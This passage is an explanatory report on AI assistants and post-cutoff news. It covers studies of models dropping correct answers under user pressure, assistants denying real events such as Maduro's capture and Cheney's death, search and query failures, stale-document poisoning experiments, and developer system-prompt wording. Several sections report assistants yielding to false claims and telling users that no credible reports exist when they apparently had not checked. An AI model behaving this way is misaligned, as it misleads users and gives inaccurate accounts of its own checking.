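Current assistants also make the opposite error. In November 2026, UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and University College London published a report on how models answer questions about climate science. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), which carries a UN News account of the report, the best models answered 88–96% of textbook-style questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by presenting invented evidence.

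*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure from users. All 15 models gave way on some answers, and some came to deny that carbon dioxide is the chief cause of global warming.

Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first disagreement. This is the most worrying part of the result, because a user who merely disagrees has given the model hardly any reason to think it was wrong. By contrast, changing an answer because of an expert's evidence can be sensible, even if the evidence later turns out to be fake.

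Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens after a model gives in to a user. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. They then contradicted the model, confidently asserted a false answer, repeated that answer and finally appealed to an authority. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, adopted the false answer on 300 of 313 questions. The newer Qwen 3.5 models adopted it less often as their size increased, from 90% in the smallest of the three to 55% in the largest.

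The models could still give the right answers. When Dutta and colleagues asked Llama again in a fresh conversation, it was right in 267 of the 300 cases, compared with 24 in the original conversation. The questions were worded differently in the two conditions, but a test with identical wording on 46 cases also showed a large gap, of 42 right answers to 16. By contrast, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model gave the right answer 93% of the time when asked again in the same conversation, just after accepting the false one, so its agreement was apparently very shallow.

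Other tests involve false claims that were already circulating. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave it misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes, both before and after it published articles on the claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports better results from a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sources. Popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

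Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that leading chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or did not recognize that a policy or figure had changed. Full Fact staff asked the chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then checked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. No chatbot repeated the central misinformation on some of the more sensitive political topics. An assistant can evidently be good at rejecting well-known falsehoods but still miss that its own information is out of date.

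### How a model can be both stubborn and pliable

The same model can be both too deferential to users and too distrustful of them. Mowshowitz described Gemini 3 as having "no spine" in the title of his review, but the model also dismissed all of Karpathy's evidence about the year as fake.

Part of the explanation may be that people are more likely to post a conversation in which the assistant calls the *New York Times* mistaken than one in which it apologizes and accepts the news. If models reject even one true statement in ten, as they did in Li and colleagues' tests, a service with many millions of users would produce many such conversations. Selective posting doesn't explain why a model accepts a user's word in one conversation and rejects it in another, and researchers have examined several possible reasons for the difference.

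A model should be harder to persuade when it is more confident in its answer, and Li and colleagues' results fit this. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B answered 50% of the arithmetic questions correctly on its own, and a correct assertion from a user multiplied its odds of answering correctly by 15.6. With reasoning, it answered 95% correctly on its own, and the multiplier fell to 3.3. GPT-4o and its smaller version relied on their own knowledge much more than the Llama models did.

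But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found almost no such effect in four of the five models it tested. Those four followed a supplied text that contradicted their memory at least 97% of the time when their confidence in the remembered fact was low, and at least 94% of the time when it was high. The test didn't prompt the models to recall their own answers first. Confidence may matter more once a model has worked out or stated an answer, as ChatGPT had before Earp showed it the article. But having stated an answer can't be enough to make a model stick to it, since the models in the climate tests had also stated their answers before they abandoned them.

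Whether a model follows a passage or its memory may depend on how plausible the passage looks. Researchers often create a conflict between the two by replacing one name in a passage with another. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* contrasts these passages, which can look implausible, with fluent ones written to support a false answer. Longpre and colleagues used name replacement in 2021, and models tended to stick to their memory. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages in 2024, and models followed them 96% of the time.

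Real news can resemble a crude substitution. To a model that has never read about Machado's Nobel Prize, a sentence about it looks like an ordinary sentence with the wrong prize in it. The false climate claims may have had some success because they were less surprising to the models, which had read them many times in training. This is only a guess, because the climate study did not compare familiar falsehoods with unfamiliar ones.

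*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which models read passages that contradicted their memory. The passages changed the models' answers less often for facts that change regularly than for facts that never change, which the researchers found counterintuitive. This finding applies directly to officeholders and software versions, and it is the reverse of what a user would want, since a president's name should be easier to update than a birthplace. However, the researchers had deliberately altered the passages, so a model that ignored one was not necessarily making a mistake.

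*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that models often repeat an outdated fact from a text even when the same context contains a correction. They use the correction more often when it names the question it answers. Confident phrasing helps less reliably. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites one group that found such phrasing made models follow a text more often in controlled tests, and another that found almost no relationship in real documents.

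The way pressure builds can also affect whether a model accepts a false claim. In one of Dutta and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3.5 4B adopted false answers 27 percentage points more often when the pressure came step by step than when it all came at once near the end. But a model may still reject a well-presented claim. ChatGPT rejected Earp's newspaper sentence even though the sentence named both the person and the prize.

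*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) comes closest to showing both faults at once. As a user's scepticism about climate science grew over five turns, a Llama model became less firm in asserting established facts, with a drop of 0.38 on the researchers' scale, but firmer in correcting climate myths, with a rise of 0.50.

This may explain why assistants wrongly correct users. They may have learned to soften when a user disputes something they have stated, but to stand firm when correcting misinformation. A model that mistakes true but unfamiliar news for misinformation would then correct the user, and do so more firmly if the user insists. This would also explain why ChatGPT and Gemini invented reasons for other people's supposed errors. One result from one Llama model on one subject is weak evidence, but researchers could easily test the idea by presenting the same recent event either as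 a challenge to something the model has just said or as a statement it is likely to read as a rumor, and comparing the replies.

A model's tendency to favor remembered answers over new information may not come from any single component. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews studies of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Yu and colleagues found in 2023 that some heads promote the remembered answer and others promote the answer in the text. Later work found that heads can swap these roles when the degree of conflict between memory and text changes slightly. Adjusting one head to make a model accept news more readily might therefore have the opposite effect in a slightly different conversation.

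### Conflicts over facts that really changed

Most of these experiments used invented conflicts, in which the supplied text was false or the question had nothing to do with time. *BlindToChange* (2026) summarizes several of the rarer tests that used real changes. In one of them, WikiRecentChanges, Wallat and colleagues (2026) took Wikidata facts, some recently changed and some unchanged, and paired each with a statement that conflicted with the model's memory.

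The reasoning of Wallat and colleagues' models mentioned a possible change for the facts that had changed, but almost never for the stable ones. An assistant needs to make this distinction, but the reasoning rarely affected the final answer. Gemini's reasoning about the date had a different flaw, because it never included the possibility that its own information was old.

*BlindToChange* also describes a 2024 study that replaced invented conflicts with real documents containing corrections. Models updated their answers more often than earlier research had suggested. Similarly, Phan and Nguyen found that small models that had never learned of Vietnam's reform mostly answered correctly after reading a passage about it. In older experiments, models may therefore have kept their answers partly because they were given artificial passages that a sensible reader would also distrust.

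The 2024 study did find that models were more likely to fail when their wrong remembered answer appeared somewhere in the text. In a chat, the assistant often puts it there itself. After ChatGPT wrote that Machado did not receive the prize, that denial was part of the context when it read the newspaper's sentence. If the same effect holds in conversations, a user might do better to start a new chat with the article at the top than to keep arguing in the old one. Dutta and colleagues' tests of fresh conversations give some reason to expect this, although they studied models that had accepted a falsehood rather than denied a truth.

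Models are also poor at reporting a disagreement without resolving it. WikiContradict (Hou et al., 2024), another study that *BlindToChange* summarizes, gave models pairs of equally credible Wikipedia passages that contradicted each other. The models rarely mentioned the contradiction. An assistant whose memory conflicts with a newer article is in a similar position, and it could tell the user that the two disagree and that the article is more recent.

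## When assistants search, and what they make of the results

An assistant with a search tool can look for evidence when its memory conflicts with what the user says. It has to decide to search, write a query, work out how old the results are, and reconcile them with what it remembers. A mistake at any of these steps can lead it to wrongly correct the user.

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, WIRED magazine asked several assistants about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), an analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review, quotes some of the answers. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search engine, suggested that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Marcus recounts the test from an email WIRED's executive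 editor sent him, and says that Claude and Google's assistant did not get the question wrong.

The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its training data could not have included the raid. But accurate reports were already online, and ChatGPT had a search tool.

### Deciding whether to search

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a cutoff, but CJR disagrees. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concludes that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

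Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't do it for every message. An automated system decides when to search, using signals such as the message's wording, and companies don't disclose how it works. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it. That is a bad rule for news, because surprising events are likely to sound like fraud and are also the ones that most need a search.

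CJR's explanation is probably right, though one answer on each date can't establish it, and there was also far more coverage to find by 5 January. Marcus found ChatGPT answering correctly a couple of hours after the test and inferred that OpenAI had patched the problem, but an assistant that searches only sometimes would produce the same pattern. A missed search also explains why ChatGPT lacked the news, but not why it didn't say that it didn't know.

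CJR calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because Perplexity dated its information to late 2025. This is too generous, because the date applied only to the statement that Maduro was still president, and the denial of an invasion had no date.

A user's account from two months earlier also suggests that ChatGPT searched too late. In *I asked ChatGPT what day Dick Cheney died*, the columnist Abernathy describes asking about the former US vice president on 5 November 2025. ChatGPT replied that Cheney was alive, more than 24 hours after news organizations around the world had reported his death. When Abernathy objected, it attributed the claim to viral posts and memes. Abernathy then pasted a link to the *New York Times* story. ChatGPT failed to open it and replied that there was no credible evidence of a death, although the link contained the words "dick-cheney-dead". It offered to check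 the major news outlets, but gave the correct date and cited other news reports only after Abernathy sent a second link, to *Newsweek*.

The offer suggests that ChatGPT had not checked those outlets when it claimed that no reputable source supported the story. This is a single account, and the transcript Abernathy published doesn't show which searches ChatGPT ran.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested more systematically when assistants decide to search. They gave five commercial products 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and only 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, but got 38 of 39 right when it did. When it didn't search, it most often chose "not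 enough information", which suggests it could detect that it lacked the information but still didn't look it up.

The wording of the question made a difference. The table compares questions with a time cue, such as "2025", "recent" or "current", to those without one.

| Product | Searched, with a time cue | Searched, without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
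| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

People often mention news without a time cue. "Why did Machado win the Nobel Peace Prize?" has none, so it may be less likely to trigger a search than a question about "this year's" prize. The comparison between products is weaker than the one between questions, because an error in the researchers' code left GPT-5 mini without the instruction they gave most of the products, which was to search only for current or obscure information. They also could not tell when Gemini had searched.

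The fifth product, Claude 3.5 Haiku, appeared to search and then abstain on 79 news questions. In 31 of those cases, its stated reason mistakenly referred to a "future" or "fictional" date. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suspect that the search results never reached its final answer, so Haiku's results may reflect a fault in the test software.

Newer models may search more readily. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, on facts that changed after 16 February 2026. Luna searched in all 1,747 trials on changed facts where it had a search tool. However, every prompt gave the date, and many asked whether a claim was accurate, which practically invites the model to check, unlike a user's passing mention of a death.

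Searching every time would not solve the problem either. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved models' responses to answerable questions but made them worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. Even when a developer instructs an assistant to search first, its query still has to find the right pages.

### Writing the query

In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name with words such as "CEO" and "leadership", received 18 results and opened none. It said that Chriss had the job, citing an outdated article on the company's site.

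Luna accepted a false statement, which is the opposite error, but the same query could also lead to a wrong correction. If a user mentions Lores and the assistant searches for Chriss, the name it remembers, it will tend to find old pages. A search for "PayPal chief executive" would favor neither name.

Poor queries seem to be common. A later revision of *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports August 2026 tests of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs. The models answered 61–71% correctly with their built-in search and 85–91% correctly with a separate system that used Google Search, so the information was available. Kale attributes most of the failures to badly worded queries and poor choices of source.

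A second search often didn't help. On a different set of questions, about older facts, GPT-5-mini was right 86% of the time after one search and 65% after two. Harder questions probably led to more searches, which would explain part of the difference. Kale also found that models became overconfident once they had a search tool, which is a problem when a query misses the news.

Training can improve the queries. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes agents that research legal questions whose answers depend on which version of a law applied at the time. Agents without extra training favored the period around their training cutoff. The researchers trained one model by rewarding correct answers, without teaching it how to word a query. It then wrote 502 queries that mentioned a time, compared with 97 to 227 for the other agents.

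The choice of source also depends on the language. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. Four answered more than 90% correctly, which shows that assistants can handle recent news well when they search. But accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89–91% in the other regions. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Across all languages, failure to find the right source caused more than 70% of the errors.

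### Reading and dating the results

A search returns links with snippets, which are short extracts from the pages. In normal use, Luna answered from snippets alone 54% of the time. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of other models the same fixed search results. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when a model opened no page and 1.3% when it opened and cited one.

Snippets were especially misleading about athletes who had changed clubs, because the old and new clubs each appeared in the snippets for about 70% of the athletes. The researchers asked three models to check 50 statements that named a player's former club. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted them.

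| Model | No evidence | List of search results | Player's Wikipedia page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 28% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 23% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 33% | 16% |

The models did better when they were given the page than when they had to find it. In all of Gemma's failures with the search results, it hadn't opened any of the pages. Qwen accepted far more outdated statements with search than with no evidence. Old snippets may have misled it, or it may have scored so well without evidence because it declined to judge the statements or rejected nearly all of them, which gives a good score when every statement is false.

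An assistant also needs to distinguish a page's date from the current date. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced RT-QA, a set of 320 Chinese questions whose answers keep changing. Each question comes with a program that collects the correct answer from a website when the test is run. In tests from 10 to 15 January 2026, the best of eight models answered 46.5% correctly.

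One question mentioned an institute founded in a certain city on 28 October 2025 and asked which exhibitions were starting "this month" at that city's museum. The agent identified the city as Shenzhen but searched for exhibitions in October 2025, although its instructions gave a current date in January 2026. The researchers call this temporal confusion. They attribute 20% of all errors to problems with dates and another 20% to relying on snippets.

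Warning the models about this helped only a little. On 20 January, Zhou and colleagues added an instruction to put the current time ahead of dates found in the results. Accuracy on questions like the one about Shenzhen was 40.4%, which they treat as confirmation of their explanation, but it had been 40.2% on 15 January without the instruction. Their test of different instructions on a Qwen model is more informative. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 28.2% when the instructions stressed current information and told it to work out dates such as "yesterday", and to 30.6% when they distinguished old dates in the results from the present.

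Always preferring the newest page would cause other errors. Someone asking whether a contract was legal in 2015, for example, needs the law as it stood then. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found that models with web search answered questions about recent law better than questions about older law, probably because search engines favor the current version of a statute.

### Reconciling the results with memory

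Old pages can also make a model get wrong something it would otherwise get right. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of official guidance or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court overturned a four-decade-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies.

The researchers first asked each question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a short document stating older guidance that had once been correct, and counted the model as poisoned if its new answer was wrong. With a neutrally labelled document and no further instruction, this happened to 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose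 to 66% and 75%. Across four domains and four models, the rate with this instruction ranged from 17% to 91%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, apparently with the same instruction.

The higher figures partly measure how well those models obeyed the prompt, so the 30% and 37% are better evidence of misplaced trust. The documents were very short, and a full web page might contain more signs of its age. Still, a developer who tells an assistant to trust documents over its memory should expect it to trust some outdated ones. The models followed up-to-date documents 97–100% of the time, so they could use a document when it was right.

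For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the same old document and changed only the date on which they had to answer, so that the guidance was either still in force or out of date. The models' answers changed little. But when the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on whether the information was in a sentence or a table.

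This suggests a good remedy for laws and software documentation, where a publisher can mark a page as superseded. It is less useful for news, because an article about a serving president has no expiry date. Ranking newer documents higher reduced poisoning by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but when they were wrong, it could rank the outdated page higher.

In these experiments, the model had learned the new fact and the old page contradicted it. The situation is worse after an event such as Maduro's capture, because an old page matches the model's memory and only the user and the newest pages contradict it.

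A model may find the newest pages and still dismiss them. *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), from the Indian news site Republic World, describes a test published on 5 January. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT found news articles and social media posts about it but treated them as speculative. When asked later whether the capture was legal, it called the event fictitious and denied that Donald Trump was the sitting president. Republic World gives the model's cutoff as August 2025, seven months after Trump took office. If that is right, the denial about Trump was a temporal default, which the model should have been able to avoid without searching.

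Walters and colleagues looked inside three models for signs of this competition between old and new information. They gave each model a list of facts that named a player's former club, followed by the player's current Wikipedia page, and measured the support for each club at successive layers of the network. When Qwen3 8B gave the wrong answer, the new club was typically ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. When Gemma answered wrongly, the old club stayed ahead. In both models, the page increased support for the new club but didn't reduce support for the old one enough. Because the prompt also named the old club, the test can't separate the influence of memory from that of the supplied text.

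Their results also show that a link doesn't guarantee that an answer is current. When models gave outdated answers with sources, 27 of the 33 relevant citations led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A user who clicks the link will often catch an outdated answer.

A user's dispute with Perplexity seems to have involved the same reluctance to accept new reports. Playing in the World Game's *The problem with Perplexity (and other AI assistants)* (2026) describes a user asking on 20 March whether the actor Chuck Norris had died. Perplexity called the news a hoax and kept denying it until the next morning, even after the user supplied reports from reliable outlets and the family's statement on Instagram. It then suggested that past hoaxes had made the true reports look like rumors. This is another after-the-fact explanation, so it isn't evidence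 of the cause, and the incident again rests on a single account. The explanation is plausible, because false reports of celebrity deaths give an assistant some reason for caution, but several news organizations and a family statement should have outweighed them.

### What it means to find no reports

Assistants often justify a denial by pointing to a lack of credible reports. How much this proves depends on the chance that a search would have found a report if the event were real. Call that chance *d*. As with a missing memory, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the chance of finding nothing about a real event, which is 1 − *d* (leaving hoaxes aside):

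odds after = odds before × (1 − *d*).

The BBC test gives a rough value of *d* for news less than a day old. The chatbots answered 89–97% of the questions correctly with search and 51–61% with search turned off. If we take the middle of each range and assume that a model answers correctly whenever it finds the right report, search succeeded about 84% of the time. The other values in the table are illustrative. As before, the user starts with odds of 9 to 1 of being right.

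| Situation | *d* | Odds after finding no report | Probability that the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search ran | 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Search within minutes | 0.2 | 7.2 to 1 | 88% |
| Search on the same day | 0.84 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Search several days later | 0.99 | 0.09 to 1 | 8% |

In the first hours after an event, journalists may not have published anything yet, and search engines may not have indexed what they did publish. After several days, an important event will have produced so many reports that finding none is strong evidence that it didn't happen. The timing depends on the event. A president's capture makes headlines worldwide within hours, but a local official's death might never appear in a search. The BBC figure comes from questions about small details, and it should be easier to confirm that a major event took place.

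A bad query lowers *d*, and so does an incomplete source, as in the citation tests where models treated a missing entry in one database as proof that a citation was invented. If an assistant hasn't searched, as seems likely at the start of the Cheney conversation, *d* is zero, and the assistant's statement that there are no credible reports is not evidence against the claim. A link that fails to open is not evidence against a claim either.

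A report found by searching is also weaker evidence in the first hours after an event. After the American activist Charlie Kirk was killed in Utah in September 2025, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI spread false and contradictory information. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025), an entry in an incident register with an AI-generated summary, describes chatbots denying the shooting and misidentifying suspects. The two errors probably had different causes. A model could deny the shooting based on its training data alone, but it more likely picked up an innocent person's name from posts online. An assistant that accepted every early report would not have denied the shooting, but it would have repeated the false accusation.

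Chatbots do better once reliable reporting on a story is available. The test by NPR and NewsGuard that Huo describes used 30 questions based on propaganda that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One false story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. Huo published the results on 30 August, when fact-checkers had had at least a month to respond to most of the stories.

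Assistants have more trouble with false details that nobody has debunked. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in questions about real news, the chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable one accepted the invented facts 64% of the time. Most of those details would have had no article refuting them. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* found that models were much better at abstaining when the search results contained direct evidence against an answer. Models seem better at using a page that contradicts a claim than at judging what it means when no page mentions the claim.

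## What developers tell their assistants to do

When an assistant doesn't search, its reply to unfamiliar news depends partly on its developer's instructions. Developers put these in the system prompt, which most keep private. Willison wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. Outsiders therefore know much more about Claude's instructions than about those for ChatGPT and Gemini.

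### Anthropic's instructions since 2024

Anthropic has been telling Claude not to deny recent news since at least 2024, though the wording has changed several times. The first three rows of the table come from Anthropic's *System Prompts*. The others come from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026), Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) and Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). (Two of the titles are in Indonesian and German because Anthropic translates its documentation. The prompts themselves are in English.)

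| Model | Date | Cutoff in the prompt | Instruction about later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | October 2024 | April 2024 | Never imply that they are rumors or inaccurate; discuss them without confirming or denying them |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | October 2024 | Explain that Claude can't know either way |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | Neither agree with claims about them nor deny them |
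| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2025 | Avoid agreeing or denying, since Claude can't check without search |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | May 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny claims that Claude can't check without search |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | June 2026 | The same, and flag any name, figure or fact that Claude can't verify |

The oldest version describes the problem most precisely. A year later, ChatGPT called a true report a rumor when it attributed the news of Dick Cheney's death to viral posts and memes. Anthropic also told Sonnet 3.5 that it could ask questions about an event and discuss its implications, which is more useful to someone who wants to talk about the news than a bare statement of neutrality.

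Opus 4's prompt included two lines that could work against the neutral rule. One warned that a user's message might contain a false statement, which Claude should check if uncertain. The other told Claude to think carefully before accepting a correction, because users sometimes make mistakes. Both are sensible, but a model that mistakes real news for a false statement could follow them and wrongly correct the user. Neither line appears in Fable 5.1's prompt.

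On 9 November 2026, the day Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic updated the prompts for Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 to mention the new model but left their instructions about the cutoff unchanged.

### The wording for Fable 5.1

Anthropic begins the paragraph by giving Claude its cutoff, the end of June 2026, so the model doesn't have to guess. It then tells Claude to answer like a well-informed person from June 2026 speaking to someone on today's date, which Anthropic's software fills in. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison points out that the current date appears nowhere else in the published prompt. Putting it near the end makes sense for caching, which saves computing power by reusing the processing of the unchanging text that comes first.

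The comparison with a person helps because someone who had been out of contact since June would expect to have missed some deaths, elections and new products by December, and wouldn't treat never having heard of an event as much evidence against it. The comparison in effect reminds the model that the chance that a real event came after the cutoff, *q* in the formula for what a missing memory proves, is above zero.

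When a user asks about an event that may have happened after the cutoff, the instructions tell Claude to admit that it often can't know whether it did. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search, so that it doesn't present an old answer as current.

Claude's instructions include a rule that it "neither confirms nor denies" users' claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without search. This rules out both wrongly correcting true claims and confirming false ones, but it also means giving the same neutral reply to a likely claim and an absurd one.

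Anthropic also tells Claude to mention its cutoff only when relevant, which keeps disclaimers out of ordinary answers. It also explains in the prompt that users can switch models during a conversation, so an earlier message giving a different cutoff may be correct.

The rule works only if Claude recognizes that a claim concerns something after June 2026. Earp's question about the Nobel Peace Prize, for example, included no date. Models also know less about the months just before their official cutoff, so an event from May 2026 may be as unfamiliar to Claude as one from July. Claude could wrongly deny the May event without breaking the rule.

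It is also unclear what Claude should do when a user pastes in a newspaper article. The article isn't a search result, so on a literal reading Claude should stay neutral about it. That would have been better than ChatGPT's reply to Earp, but it would still waste good evidence.

In another part of the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to trust its memory over the user. Claude may reproduce song lyrics and poems first published before 1929, but it must judge a work's date by what it knows "rather than the person's say-so". This is reasonable because a model's memory of a famous song from decades ago should be fairly reliable, and someone who wants the lyrics has a reason to give a false date. These reasons don't apply when a user mentions last week's election.

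### The president and the suspended models

Anthropic has also written individual facts into its prompts. Opus 4's prompt stated that Donald Trump had defeated Kamala Harris in the November 2024 election, had taken office on 20 January 2025 and was the current president. Willison explains that Opus 4.6 needed a similar line because, without it, the model would deny that Trump was president, given its cutoff and what it had learned about his false claim to have won the 2020 election.

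If that's right, the model rejected a true statement because it resembled a well-known false one. This would fit the idea that assistants sometimes mistake news for misinformation, but Willison's post doesn't include an example of the denial.

The general rule about events after the cutoff would not have prevented this error in Opus 4 or Haiku 4.5, because their prompts put the cutoff at the end of January 2025, eleven days after the inauguration. Their training data should have included the change of president, but it probably contained far more text from the years when Joe Biden was in office.

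Anthropic dropped the line from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026. By then, a year of text about Trump's second term was available for training. The prompt for Haiku 4.5 still included the line in November 2026.

A newer notice concerns Anthropic's own models. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access to both three days later to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Because these events came after Opus 5's cutoff, Anthropic described them in that model's prompt. It told Claude to confirm them if asked and added that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened".

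Willison thinks the notice is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. The general rule already covered the suspension, but Claude could not have confirmed this major news about its own developer by following that rule alone. The explicit ban on denial also suggests that Anthropic had seen Claude deny such events despite the general rule, or at least thought it might.

The notice is better designed than the line about the president. It says that Claude knows of the events only from the notice, links to Anthropic's statement, and tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search. The line about the president gives the inauguration date but doesn't say that the information could become outdated. If Anthropic left that line in place after Trump's successor took office, Claude would have a written reason to tell users who named the new president that they were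 wrong.

Fable 5.1's prompt has no notice about the suspension, presumably because that model's cutoff is the end of June. But Anthropic restored access on 1 July, so the model's training data may include the suspension but not how it ended.

### Why single-fact patches can't scale

To add a fact to a prompt, a developer has to predict that users will ask about it and that the model will get it wrong. Anthropic can make that prediction for the American presidency and its own products. But Haiku 4.5's prompt contains nothing about Machado's Nobel Prize or Maduro's capture, although both happened long after the model's cutoff and other assistants have denied both.

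There are also far too many recent facts to list in a prompt. Hossain and colleagues' collection of new officeholders, chief executives and coaches averages about 580 changes a year. At ten words each, these would add nearly 6,000 words to the prompt for every year since the cutoff, and the list would still leave out deaths, prizes, prices and software.

Developers also have to keep every patch current for every model still in use. Anthropic did not change Haiku 4.5's prompt between 18 January and 7 October 2026. Throughout that period, the prompt listed Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as the newest Claude models, while Anthropic's June prompt for Fable 5 listed Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's instructions therefore gave it reason to doubt a user who mentioned Fable 5 that summer. Anthropic added the notice about the suspension to Haiku's prompt nearly four months after the event.

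Even a prompt that Anthropic updates regularly can keep an outdated phrase. In Opus 5's July prompt, Anthropic explained that some questions meant for Fable 5 went to Opus 5 instead and called this "very recent!", a phrase that was still there in November. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls models and products a moving target that prompts have to accommodate.

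Longer prompts may also work less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic as saying that the newest models do better with a smaller prompt. He was talking about instructions and examples for a coding tool, so this is only indirect evidence about lists of facts.

Search is a better source for most news, and Anthropic's general instructions point to it repeatedly, but the published prompts omit the instructions for using it. When Willison questioned Fable 5.1, its replies described separate blocks of text covering web search, citations and other features. A model's prompt is part of its input, so its account of the prompt is more credible than its account of its own training. But outsiders can't check what Anthropic tells Claude to do when search results contradict its memory.

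### Google's advice to developers

Google's *Prompt design strategies* suggests lines for developers to add to their Gemini 3 Flash prompts. One is an instruction to follow the supplied date when writing search queries, followed by "Remember it is 2026 this year." Another gives the model's cutoff as January 2025.

The reminder about the year will be wrong from 1 January 2027 in any product whose developer forgets to change it. Google may also have to update the year in its own prompts. Mintlify's *Gemini 3 Flash*, an unofficial copy of a Gemini prompt, includes a similar reminder that it is 2025. *Accidentally Uncovering the Gemini Flash 3 System Prompt*, published by errorcodezero, contains another unofficial copy that gives the year as 2026. Google hasn't confirmed either copy, but both closely match its advice to developers.

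The same instruction refers to a date that the model has already received, so it is odd that the model also needs the reminder. Google presumably found that supplying the date wasn't always enough, which would fit van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a model can state the right year and still treat it as the future.

Google's suggested lines don't cover what to do when a user reports something from after the cutoff. The copy from Mintlify includes an instruction to "politely correct significant misinformation". If that is a real Gemini prompt, the instruction could encourage wrong corrections, because a model that mistook news for misinformation would be following it by contradicting the user.

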